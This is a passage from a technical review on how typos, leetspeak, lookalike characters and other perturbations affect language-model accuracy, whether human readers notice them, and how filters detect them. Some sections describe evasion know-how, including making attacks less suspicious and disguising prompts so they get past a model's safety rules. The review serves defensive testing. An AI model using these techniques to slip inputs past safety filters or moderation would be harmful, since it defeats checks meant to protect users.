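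Of the problems that the models had solved when clean, they answered 77% wrongly after a letter-swap function altered a number, compared with 33% when it left the numbers intact. Some swaps in numbers change the problem itself, so part of the loss on GSM8K comes from questions whose correct answer has changed. But the 33% error rate with intact numbers shows that damaged words also do plenty of harm.

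### The awkward result for fragmentation

Zhu and colleagues compared the effects of fragmentation and added length on 500 problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.4% of the clean problems, 68.6% of those with filler words, 66.2% of those with neutral padding and 64.2% of those with keyboard slips in 10% of the words. The padded problems, included as a control, were as long as those with keyboard slips, but the slips caused eight times as much fragmentation. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that fragmentation causes the loss in accuracy.

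Letter swaps don't fit this pattern, because they fragmented the text as much as keyboard slips did, yet the model still solved 68.2% of the problems, more than with harmless padding. The gap between padding and keyboard slips is also only 10 problems in 500, or 2 points. If one answer in ten differed between those two runs, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points either way, wider than the gap.

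Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the exception and rely instead on a statistical model of 4,160 questions from all four benchmarks, in which the odds of a flip to a wrong answer nearly double with each standard deviation of extra fragmentation. But the data mix perturbation rates from 5% to 30%, and the published model doesn't adjust for the rate. A higher rate fragments more words and damages more information, so the two effects are hard to separate.

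A smaller test on Llama-3.3-70B suggests that accuracy depends on the kind of fragments, not their number. Errors typical of scanning software, such as confusing similar letters, fragmented words about three times as much at a rate of 20% as letter swaps did at 10%. Yet the model solved 93 of 100 GSM8K problems with the scanning errors, compared with 79 with the letter swaps and 95 with clean text. Zhu and colleagues think that the scanning errors split words into pieces the model had often met in training. This agrees with the finding of Zhuo and colleagues that splitting clean text into single characters lowers large models' performance only slightly.

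The size of the losses raises a more practical problem. The same model, benchmark and nominal rate gave very different results in different parts of the paper:

| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, 10% of words | Problems | Loss, keyboard slips | Loss, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000, three seeds | 18.0 | 27.8 |
| Control of equal length | 500 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Repair test | 100 | 16 | 14 |
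| Restoring attention and content | 100 | not tested | 34 |
| Replacing damaged token content only | 100 | 38 | not tested |

Small samples explain some of the variation, but not a range of 1 to 34 points for letter swaps. Zhu and colleagues say they used different questions and prompt templates for the repair tests, but they don't explain why the equal-length control gave such small losses. A tester should therefore compare a new result only with a clean run from the same experiment, and treat any single figure for "the loss at 10%" with caution.

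### Why repair did not reliably help

If typos cause harm by corrupting the input, correcting the input should help. Zhu and colleagues tested three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B: a spellchecker, a warning in the prompt that the text was noisy, and self-repair, in which the model rewrites the question before answering. They report the results as percentages of the loss, and this table converts those percentages to questions out of 100.

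| | BoolQ, keyboard slips | BoolQ, letter swaps | GSM8K, keyboard slips | GSM8K, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to the perturbation | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Change with spellchecker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Change with warning | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Change with self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

The spellchecker's effects are too small to distinguish from chance. It is known to handle letter swaps poorly, because it can change the misspelling into a correctly spelled but wrong word. A wrong word can do more harm than a fragment because it doesn't look like an error.

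Self-repair severely reduced accuracy on BoolQ because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. But it recovered half of the GSM8K problems lost to keyboard slips. Using the much larger Llama-3.3-70B as the rewriter recovered all the accuracy lost to keyboard slips on BoolQ and made no difference in the other three tests.

Zhu and colleagues also built a program that detects damaged words without seeing the clean text. It did this fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The program then replaced each suspect word with a common dictionary word one or two edits away. This restored the original word 67 to 70% of the time, but reasoning accuracy did not clearly improve in any of eight tests and clearly fell in one.

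All four models returned to their clean accuracy when given the exact original tokens. This was inevitable, since they were then reading the clean question, but it shows that the damage was in the input. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Qwen3-30B with invisible characters. The model solved 93% of the problems it had first copied out correctly, but only 28% of those it had copied out with errors.

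If 12 has become 21, a program can't detect the error from the number alone, and it can't recover the original unless the text repeats it. Zhu and colleagues extend this limit to typos in general and argue that developers should instead build robustness into models, for example by training them on randomly split words. That conclusion goes too far for ordinary words. People can read "porblem", so the information is still there, and a better rewriter than the ones tested might recover it. Tests of a repair tool should also include clean questions, since the tool can lower accuracy by rewriting text that had no mistakes.

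### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* covers more models and more kinds of change. Its main results come from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, tested on six multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects such as general knowledge, science, maths and logic. Its typo function gives each word a 50% chance of an error but does not change equations or mathematical expressions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from typos | Loss from runs of extra spaces |
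|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 74.0% | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 |

The most quoted figure, a drop of about 21%, comes from adding five quotation marks to each end of Llama-3.1-8B's prompt, not from typos. The same change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 1.9 points.

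*Brittlebench* also measures how unstable a model's answers are. It gives the model each question in many versions and splits the variation in correctness into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variation between easy and hard questions, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variation between versions of the same question. Suppose a model sees three questions in four versions each. It answers the first correctly in all four versions, the second in none and the third in two. The total variance is 0.25, and a third of it comes from the versions. In the real tests, the share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The models answered each version only once, so these shares include any randomness in their answers and are upper limits on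 the variation the versions cause.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. However, two models with nearly equal scores can swap places when their results change on only a few questions. A second clean run would show how often the ranking changes without any perturbation.

Written reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, deleted short words and extra spaces, from 2.8 points to 2.4. This analysis covers far more questions than the thinking test on GPT-5.4, but it leaves out those where the program couldn't find an answer in the model's reply. If perturbations make such failures more common, the true losses are larger.

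The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. Changes to words lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 50.2%, while characters added at the ends of the prompt lowered it to 20.5%. Llama-3.3-70B solved only 53.8% of the clean problems, although it solved 92% and 95% in two tests by Zhu and colleagues, and additions to the prompt such as a persona or an emotional phrase raised its score to 65.6%. The marking program probably missed many correct answers because of their format. On a programming benchmark, models copied split words such as "numbe r" into their code, which then failed to run even where the logic was right. Testers should therefore read a sample of the wrong answers before blaming the model's reasoning.

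### Compressed models and leetspeak

*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* compares compressed models with the originals after making a fixed number of edits, 4 or 16, to each prompt. The edits use leetspeak or one of 14 other perturbations. The models answer each of 1,000 trivia questions in at most 20 tokens, with some randomness in their choice of words. The table gives the accuracy of the uncompressed models, averaged over all 15 perturbations.

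| Model | Clean | 4 edits | 16 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 33.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 54.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 72.8% | 70.6% | 50.3% |

The 70B model was only slightly better than the 8B model on clean questions but far better after four edits, a difference that testing only on clean questions would not reveal. At 16 edits, the 8B model's results had a standard deviation of 15.6 points, apparently because some kinds of edit did much more harm than others. The study shows results for each perturbation only in a chart without printed values, so it gives no exact figure for leetspeak.

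Some compressed models were better at assigning lower certainty to their wrong answers. This is the improvement behind the claim in the paper's abstract that compression makes models more robust. It helps someone who wants to discard doubtful answers, but it doesn't mean that the models answered more questions correctly.

### Why the losses differ so much

*Brittlebench* disturbs about half the words and finds losses of 4 to 9 points from typos. Zhu and colleagues disturb a tenth and find losses of 7 to 28 points on GSM8K. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) uses a typo rate of 0.7 on GSM8K and finds losses of about 5 to 7 points for the strongest models and 18 to 19 for weaker ones. The nominal rate is clearly a poor guide to the damage, for several reasons:

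- **The unit of the rate.** Four edits can damage most of the words in "What is the capital of France?" but only a small part of a long maths problem. A share of words keeps the damage more even across questions of different lengths.
- **Numbers.** Sparing mathematical expressions removes some of the most harmful changes. The typo function of Zhu and colleagues can alter numbers, and GSM8K answers depend on them.
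- **The form of the answer.** In a multiple-choice test, the options give clues to damaged words and a guess is sometimes right. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.5% on clean questions in *Brittlebench*, where guessing would score roughly 25%, so a loss of 9 points is about half of what it had to lose.
- **The model.** Letter swaps at 10% cost Llama-3.3-70B 13 points on GSM8K, less than half the loss of Llama-3.1-8B.

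Rankings of perturbations change for the same reasons. In the main tests of Zhu and colleagues, letter swaps did more harm than keyboard slips to every model on GSM8K. On average over the four benchmarks, however, letter swaps did less harm than keyboard slips to GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Extra spaces harmed Claude Opus 4.5 more than typos did, but harmed GPT-5 less. A claim that a model withstands typos, or that one perturbation is stronger than another, therefore applies only to the task, edit function and prompt tested. Someone choosing a model for a particular job should repeat the comparison on questions from that job.

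## Testing whether readers notice

People who read a perturbed text usually have no reason to look for changes, so a study of whether they notice should avoid giving them one for as long as possible. It should also measure how often they suspect unaltered texts.

### How to run a reader study

1. Choose texts of the kind the intended readers see, and leave any mistakes in the originals. If the tester corrects them, every typo becomes proof of alteration.
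2. Give each reader only one version of each text, so that nobody can compare versions.
3. Mix in at least as many unaltered texts as altered ones, in random order.
4. Show the texts one at a time, in the program and font that the readers would normally use.
5. Begin with the task itself, such as solving the apple problem, so that the same study also checks whether the answer survives.
6. Ask whether anything looked odd, and then whether a computer altered the text. A reader may see "applws" and blame a careless typist, so the two questions can get different answers.
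7. Ask for the altered words last, because this question reveals that there may be some.

After the first text, readers know what questions to expect, so only their first set of answers shows what they would notice without a warning. A tester who needs to measure this should recruit more people and analyse the first texts separately.

Let $H$ be the share of altered texts that readers judge to be altered, and $F$ the share of unaltered texts that they judge to be altered. $F$ is the false-alarm rate. A value of 60% for $H$ means that the change is easy to spot if $F$ is 5%, but that readers are only guessing if $F$ is also 60%. In an even mix of altered and unaltered texts, the share of correct judgements is

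$$\frac{H+(1-F)}{2}.$$

Detecting a small difference in suspicion takes many judgements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, a tester needs about 290 judgements of each kind of text, and more if the same people judge many texts.

Invisible characters are a useful check on the method. If the screen doesn't show them, $H$ and $F$ should differ only by chance. A clear gap suggests that the font or program has made the characters visible.

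### Nine word-replacement attacks

Morris and colleagues tested whether people could spot film reviews altered by TextFooler, an attack that swaps influential words for synonyms until a classifier gets the review wrong. Half the reviews were altered, and ten judges voted on each one. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reports that the judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The votes varied a lot between reviews. One unaltered review, containing the words "tearjerker" and "brogue", got five votes out of ten for "computer-altered". Another review got one such vote both before and after TextFooler changed "special" to "singular".

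The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), recruited 378 adults, about half through a paid survey site, and showed them film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Nine attacks had replaced words in some of the reviews to fool a classifier that judges whether a review is positive.

Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time. They answered questions about each review's sentiment, grammar and clarity, then judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Participants judged 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered, so by the formula above, 69% of their judgements were correct. If the 69.2% reported by Morris and colleagues also covers both real and altered texts, as the 50% baseline suggests, the two results are almost identical.

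The table shows the results for each attack as percentages. The last column is the share of reviews whose sentiment readers still judged correctly.

| Attack | Judged computer-altered | Altered words found, number not told | Altered words found, number told | Sentiment judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 46.5 | 47.5 | 46.3 | 84.2 |
| BAE | 50.6 | 35.1 | 45.3 | 55.4 |
| CLARE | 55.9 | 45.4 | 39.4 | 55.4 |
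| IGA | 59.1 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 87.5 |
| TextFooler | 61.5 | 45.0 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9 | 30.3 | 44.3 | 71.1 |
| Kuleshov | 63.9 | 57.6 | 65.9 | 86.8 |
| PWWS | 65.5 | 50.3 | 63.7 | 74.8 |
| PSO | 68.5 | 46.7 | 54.7 | 63.5 |
| All attacks | 60.3 | 45.3 | 52.4 | 71.9 |
| Unaltered reviews | 21.4 | | | 88.8 |

Reviews altered by BAE and CLARE raised less suspicion than those altered by most of the other attacks, but readers judged their sentiment hardly better than by guessing. Both attacks use a language model to choose words that fit the sentence, and a word can fit while reversing the meaning. A low suspicion rate therefore counts in an attack's favor only if the correct answer stays the same.

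The two overall figures for finding altered words, 45.28% and 52.38%, come from different settings. In the first, participants marked words only in texts they had already judged to be computer-altered, and they could mark as many as they liked. Assuming they would have found none in the texts they did not suspect, they found only about 27% of all the altered words ($0.6033 \times 0.4528$). In the second, participants saw four other altered texts and had to pick exactly as many words as the attack had changed. In a 20-word text with 4 altered words, picking 4 words at random would find 20% of the altered words on average.

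Neither figure includes a penalty for marking unaltered words. A reader allowed unlimited choices could score 100% by marking every word. A tester should also report the share of marked words that had been altered.

Participants' suspicion was closely related to how clear they found the text. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", not much more than the 21.4% of unaltered texts they suspected. Suspicion also rose with the number of altered words.

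Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that perceived grammar errors don't make readers suspicious, but their table may show the opposite. It gives a suspicion rate of 44.6% for the answer "yes" and 73.0% for "no", and the question in their questionnaire was whether the text respects the rules of grammar. If the table uses the answers to that question, readers were more often suspicious of texts they considered ungrammatical.

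Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks that change characters, saying that people detect them easily and that spelling and grammar checkers can even reverse them. Without such texts, their study can't confirm this. They cite a paper on automatic grammar correction, which is weak evidence of what readers notice.

### Typos compared with odd synonyms

Tonni and colleagues did include typos, in the journal version of the 2024 study with the "gaced" example. They used one typo attack and three word-replacement attacks to alter film reviews averaging 21 words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw one review at a time and rated it from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

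| Text | Mean suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 2.05 | 17% |
| Alzantot (synonyms) | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi (typos) | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE (words chosen by a language model) | 2.68 | 35% |

The typo attack and BAE aroused significantly more suspicion than the originals. The other two attacks fell just short of a significant difference.

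A single typo can still look more innocent than an odd synonym, because people often mistype but rarely write phrases like "usa childish comedies". Bayes' rule shows how this works:

$$\frac{P(\text{altered}\mid\text{oddity})}{P(\text{unaltered}\mid\text{oddity})}=\frac{P(\text{altered})}{P(\text{unaltered})}\times\frac{P(\text{oddity}\mid\text{altered})}{P(\text{oddity}\mid\text{unaltered})}.$$

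Suppose a reader believes that a computer has altered one review in 50, that a typo is 10 times as common in altered reviews as in ordinary ones, and that an odd synonym is 200 times as common. With these invented numbers, the reader should put the chance of alteration at 17% after seeing a typo and 80% after seeing an odd synonym. If the reader instead expects half the reviews to be altered, as people in a survey may, the chances rise to 91% and 99.5%, so a typo arouses almost as much suspicion as an odd synonym.

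The number of typos matters too. Tonni and colleagues let the attack change up to half the words in a review. Six misspellings in a 21-word review are harder to excuse than one, while many synonyms fit well enough to go unnoticed. The higher average for typos therefore doesn't show that one typo is more suspicious than one bad synonym. A fair comparison would use the same number of changed words for both.

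The rating scale also fails to capture some cases where workers notice a change. A worker who saw "gaced" and took it for a human typo would rate the review 1 or 2, the same as a worker who missed it. This is why it helps to ask separately whether anything looked odd.

The results depend heavily on the cut-off used to convert ratings into yes-or-no answers. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, workers suspected 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the originals. If every rating above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues point out that the second method comes closer to the 60% that Dyrmishi and colleagues reported for altered text. But its false-alarm rate is 61%, compared with 21% in the earlier study. With either cut-off, the gap between altered and original reviews is only 10 points, compared with 39 in the earlier study. Participants in that study had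 to think about grammar and clarity first, which may have made them read more carefully.

The two studies' results also differ for individual attacks. BAE was the most suspicious attack in the later study and the second least suspicious in the earlier one. Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why.

Instructions affect how suspicious readers are. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers, correctly, that most of the reviews were altered. The mean rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60 for all texts and from 2.05 to 2.42 for the original reviews, but the order of the attacks stayed the same. Comparing attacks within one survey is therefore safer than comparing suspicion levels across surveys with different instructions.

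Readers also disagree with one another. Three paid workers rated each of 315 reviews, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. Three native speakers whom the researchers knew disagreed about as much, so carelessness among the paid workers probably doesn't explain the disagreement. One reader's opinion that a perturbation "looks fine" is therefore very weak evidence that other readers would agree.

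### Can a program stand in for readers?

Reader studies are slow, so Tonni and colleagues trained a program to predict the ratings. It combines a language model that processes the review's text and a second model that uses 322 numerical features, including grammar scores and a suspicion rating from GPT-4.

The program's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the human ratings, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in the ratings ($0.515^2 \approx 0.27$). The correlation was 0.49 for typos, 0.37 for TextFooler, 0.22 for Alzantot and 0.15 for BAE, so the program was least reliable on BAE, the attack that readers found most suspicious.

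Standard measures of similarity between the original and altered text were much worse. None of the eleven that Tonni and colleagues tried had a correlation stronger than 0.14, positive or negative, so a tester can't use a high similarity score as evidence that readers won't be suspicious.

Even a weak predictor of suspicion can help an attacker. Tonni and colleagues made TextFooler reject any version with a predicted suspicion above 2.5 and compared the results with ordinary TextFooler output on 23 reviews. In 18 of the 23 pairs, most readers judged the new version more human. Its mean suspicion rating was 2.26, against 2.61 for the ordinary version. The sample is small, but it suggests that a careful attacker may be able to hide changes better than the suspicion rates for standard attacks indicate.

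### Odd changes beside the original

In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (November 2025), the same three researchers, Tonni, Faustini and Dras, looked at which replacements strike people as especially odd. They showed workers each original next to its TextFooler version, with the changed words in colour, and had them rate the pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Since the colours gave away every change, the ratings measure how different the texts seem, not whether anyone would notice the changes.

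The researchers examined three types of change in 1,800 customer reviews:

- The 100 pairs with a changed name, such as "china" (the country) becoming "porcelain", had a mean rating of 3.12, compared with 2.82 for all pairs.
- The 598 pairs with a wrong form of a word, such as "technician" for "technical", averaged 2.84.
- The 22 pairs with a foreign word, such as the French "lois" for "bill", averaged 2.78.

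Only changed names had a statistically significant effect, and the three types together explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. With only 22 examples, the study could easily have missed an effect of foreign words.

The researchers then blocked all three types of change and produced new versions of the 449 pairs that workers had rated 4 or 5. Ratings improved for 247 of them. Some improvement was likely anyway, because a pair that gets an unusually bad rating from one worker will often get a better one from the next. The experiment needed a control group in which workers rated the same pairs again without modification. The reported fall in the overall mean, from 2.82 to 2.54, is even less informative, because the researchers used a new version only where it had improved the rating, so the mean could only go down.

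### Legible text can still look altered

In Eger and colleagues' human test, people read accented and similar-looking letters with little trouble, but the accents in a word like "Ĉôļŭmbîâ" are obvious. Numbers were especially hard to recover, which matters more in a maths problem than in a news sentence.

Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) studied legibility on a much larger scale in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*. They replaced letters in 7,600 common English words with similar-looking characters, chosen from more than 12,000. Workers saw two altered versions of a word, without the original, and chose the more legible one or said that both or neither were legible. The dataset, LEGIT, contains about 30,000 judgements. For the test words, three workers judged each pair, and at least two of them agreed in 92.7% of cases.

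These judgements probably somewhat overstate how easy the words are to read. The two versions often have different letters altered, so workers can use each to help read the other. Workers also didn't have to type the word, so someone who misread it could still call it legible.

Seth and colleagues trained models to predict the judgements. The best one reached an F1 score of 0.91 in deciding whether a word was legible and picked the more legible of two versions 86% of the time. About two thirds of the test words were legible, so a program that always answered "legible" would score about 0.81 if F1 is calculated for the legible words, which makes the 0.91 less impressive. The model is still a better guide than simple counts. A formula based on the share of letters replaced and how far down the list of similar characters each replacement came matched the researchers' own judgements only 56.7%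 of the time. Testers therefore can't assume that a low perturbation rate keeps a word legible.

Like Eger and colleagues, they didn't ask whether people would notice the change. Most people who can read "εrgo" would also notice that its first letter is strange.

### The kinds of change that remain untested

None of these studies measures whether people notice or suspect leetspeak, random capitals, shuffled words, abbreviations or lookalike characters during ordinary reading. The closest evidence on shuffled letters comes from Tonni and colleagues, whose typo attack sometimes swaps letters, but they don't report swaps separately. Dyrmishi and colleagues also list an older attack, *TextBugger* (2019), for which 297 people judged whether words had been altered. Tonni and colleagues classify *TextBugger* as a character attack, so it may be a better starting point for studying character changes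 than the nine word-replacement attacks.

Readers will obviously see the digits in "4ppl35", but it is much less clear whether they would suspect a computer or assume that a person wrote it that way for fun or to get past a moderator. A Cyrillic а should go unnoticed in a font that draws it exactly like the Latin letter. A reader study is most useful for changes that are visible but easy to miss, such as one misplaced capital, two swapped letters in a long word or a lookalike character that is slightly too wide.

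The suspicion studies also used only reviews, which people tend to skim. Someone solving the apple problem has to read every number and most of the words, so they may notice changes they would miss in a film review. But they may also pay little attention to spelling while concentrating on the arithmetic. To measure how noticeable a perturbation is in reasoning problems, testers should therefore collect judgements on those problems, at each perturbation rate used in the accuracy test.

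## Testing whether a filter notices

Filters and human readers notice different changes. Putting a zero-width space inside "apples" in the apple problem leaves the screen looking the same, but a one-line search for that character code finds it. If all the words are shuffled, any reader will stop at "apples gives Lena 5 left has", but a program that checks characters finds nothing wrong because the text contains exactly the same characters as the original. A spellchecker also misses the change because the spelling of every word is the same. Text that people readily recognise as harmful can also escape automated moderation.

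Testing a filter requires the same two numbers as a reader study: the detection rate $D$, which is the share of altered inputs the filter flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$. A defender should measure $D$ separately for each kind of perturbation and each perturbation rate, and $F$ on ordinary inputs to the system being protected.

### Checks on character codes

The simplest check is a list of allowed characters. The apple problem uses only ASCII, the basic set of unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. A filter that allows nothing else will flag every zero-width character, text-direction control and Cyrillic lookalike. It will also flag "café", the £ sign and the curly quotation marks often found in text pasted from a word processor.

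A list of forbidden characters causes fewer false alarms but is easier to get wrong. Unicode puts zero-width spaces and text-direction controls in a category called format characters. The variation selectors in Zhuo and colleagues' exam scheme belong to another category, nonspacing marks, so a filter that looks only for format characters would miss them. The Unicode property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point covers both groups. Backspaces need a separate rule because they are ordinary control characters.

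Unicode normalisation rewrites different encodings of the same character in a standard form. The NFC form turns an e followed by a separate accent into the single character é. NFKC does this too, and also replaces variants such as superscripts and double-width letters with plain characters. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), all the standard forms leave ASCII text unchanged. Normalisation therefore doesn't change random capitals, typos, shuffled words or leetspeak made with digits.

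Normalisation also leaves most lookalikes unchanged, because a Cyrillic а is a different letter from a Latin a, not a variant of it. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested this on a program that detects machine-written text. When they replaced 20% of characters with lookalikes, 41% of the texts escaped detection. The figure was still 41% after NFKC normalisation, but a table that mapped common lookalikes to Latin letters reduced it to 2%.

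A lookalike table can also flag a text without changing it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) describes a comparison that works in four steps:

1. Separate letters from their accents.
2. Delete the characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with a standard representative of its shape.
4. Separate any accents again.

Two strings are confusable if they give the same result. A fuller version first puts the characters in display order, so it can also handle text-direction controls. This comparison needs a reference, such as a list of known names. Without one, a filter can look for words that mix alphabets, such as "pаypаl" with a Cyrillic а. That check misses a word written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes, such as "ѕсоре".

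Lower-casing repairs random capitals, except where capitals carry meaning. A filter can flag random capitals by counting capitals that follow a lowercase letter, as in "hEaT". Names such as "McDonald" and "iPhone" will also trigger this check.

### Spelling checks and perplexity

A spelling filter flags a text if too many of its words are missing from the filter's dictionary. It catches most leetspeak, typos and shuffled letters, but not a typo that forms another word, such as "fives" for "gives". The spellchecker tested by Zhu and colleagues did not reliably restore accuracy, but flagging a text is easier than correcting it because the filter only has to detect that "porblem" is not a word.

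Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text and gives each token $t_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it. For $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A filter flags texts whose perplexity is above a chosen level. It can also check short stretches separately, so that a long normal passage can't hide a strange one.

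Of the checks described here, perplexity is the only one likely to catch shuffled words, because it depends on word order. It should be much higher for "apples gives Lena 5" than for "Lena has 12 apples". But unusual names, poetry and program code can also raise perplexity, and it is unreliable on short texts because it averages over few words. A defender who needs to catch shuffled words should therefore test perplexity on ordinary and shuffled questions of the same length and subject.

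### Characters per token

Altered words tend to fragment, which lowers the average number of characters per token:

$$\text{CPT}=\frac{\text{number of characters}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

If "apples" is one token, its score is $6/1=6$. If "4ppl35" splits into "4", "ppl" and "35", its score is $6/3=2$. The split is illustrative, as before, but most tokenizers should show a similar drop.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, turned this measure into a filter for prompts disguised to get past a model's safety rules. They collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and altered each in five ways: leetspeak, reversed text, a cipher that shifts each letter by three places, and two computer encodings (Base64 and binary). For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated clean from altered prompts. The filter flags any prompt that scores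 below the threshold.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy on clean and leetspeak prompts | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | about 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | about 1.2% |

Zychlinski and Kainan report accuracy and F1 but not separate detection and false-alarm rates. The last column follows from the equal numbers of clean and leetspeak prompts. If the overall error rate is 0.4%, the filter wrongly flags at most 0.8% of clean prompts, which would happen if every error were a false alarm.

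The actual false-alarm rates are probably close to these limits. For each tokenizer, the filter's accuracy was the same on leetspeak, the letter cipher, Base64 and binary, although these look very different. The four comparisons share only the clean prompts, so most of the errors were probably clean prompts that the filter flagged. If so, the filter also detected nearly all of the leetspeak.

These results come from unusually heavy leetspeak, in which every a, b, e, g, i, l, o, s and t became a digit. Lighter leetspeak is harder to catch. The apple problem has 75 characters, so if it has 20 tokens, its score is $75/20=3.75$. Changing only "apples", which occurs twice, might add four tokens and lower the score to $75/24\approx3.1$, still above the GPT-4o threshold. Changing nine words might add 18 tokens and lower the score to about 2.0, which the filter would flag.

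For texts that are only partly disguised, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest scoring a small window of tokens at a time. In their example, a five-token window picks out a disguised passage inside a normal one. But each extra window is another chance for a false alarm. A 500-token text contains 100 separate five-token windows, and if each had an independent 0.8% chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag 55% of clean texts ($1-0.992^{100}$). Windows in real text aren't independent, and short windows could have a higher or lower false-alarm rate, so a defender has to measure the rate for whole texts.

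Zychlinski and Kainan say the method works on prompts as short as about three tokens. That may be true of ordinary words, but the method is likely to misjudge short calculations. "12 - 5 = 7" has 10 characters and may take seven tokens, which gives a score of about 1.4. Nearly 60% of the clean prompts came from two datasets, on a science exhibit and the computer game Dota 2, so the published accuracy is weak evidence about maths questions. Zychlinski and Kainan also seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make a filter look slightly better than it is.

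Even unaltered Chinese and Arabic text has few characters per token. To recognise such text, Zychlinski and Kainan add the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character into several meaningless pieces. They did not test altered text in these languages.

They also compared their measure with perplexity, using three small language models. Perplexity alone didn't clearly separate clean prompts from disguised ones, but the two measures together did. Counting characters per token also takes much less computation, since the system has to tokenize the text anyway, while perplexity requires running a language model.

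### Which check catches which change

Most entries in this table follow from how the checks work, not from published tests. "Likely" means the change should raise perplexity, but a defender would need to confirm it.

| Perturbation | Allowed codes (ASCII) | NFKC | Lookalike table | Capitals check | Spelling | Perplexity | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak with digits | no | no | a few digits | no | yes | partly | if most words change |
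| Random capitals | no | no | no | yes | depends on program | likely | partly |
| Typos and shuffled letters | no | no | no | no | yes, except real words | likely | if there are many |
| Shuffled words | no | no | no | no | no | likely | no |
| Abbreviations | no | no | no | no | often | sometimes | rarely |
| Synonyms | no | no | no | no | no | sometimes | no |
| Lookalike letters | yes | styled letters only | yes, if listed | no | usually | likely | if there are many |
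| Zero-width characters | yes | no | if it deletes them | no | depends on program | likely | if there are many |
| Text-direction controls | yes | no | if it reorders the text | no | depends on program | sometimes | rarely |

### False alarms when altered inputs are rare

Tests often use as many altered texts as clean ones, but most real inputs are clean. If a share $r$ of inputs is altered, the chance that a flagged input really is altered is

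$$P(\text{altered}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{rD}{rD+(1-r)F}.$$

Suppose a filter detects 99% of altered inputs and wrongly flags 0.8% of clean ones. The table shows what happens with 100,000 inputs.

| Share altered | Altered inputs | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 49,500 | 400 | 99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 792 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 799 | 11% |
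| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 800 | 1% |

The same filter is almost always right in a balanced test, but when only one input in 1,000 is altered, about eight in nine of its flags are wrong. Blocking every flagged input would turn away 799 innocent users for every 99 altered messages it stopped. For 91% of flags to be correct when altered inputs are this rare, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01%.

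Requiring two checks to agree before flagging an input can reduce false alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and their mistakes are independent, only about 6 clean inputs in 100,000 trigger both. But false alarms often have a common cause. Program code, for example, can trigger both a spelling check and a check for few characters per token.

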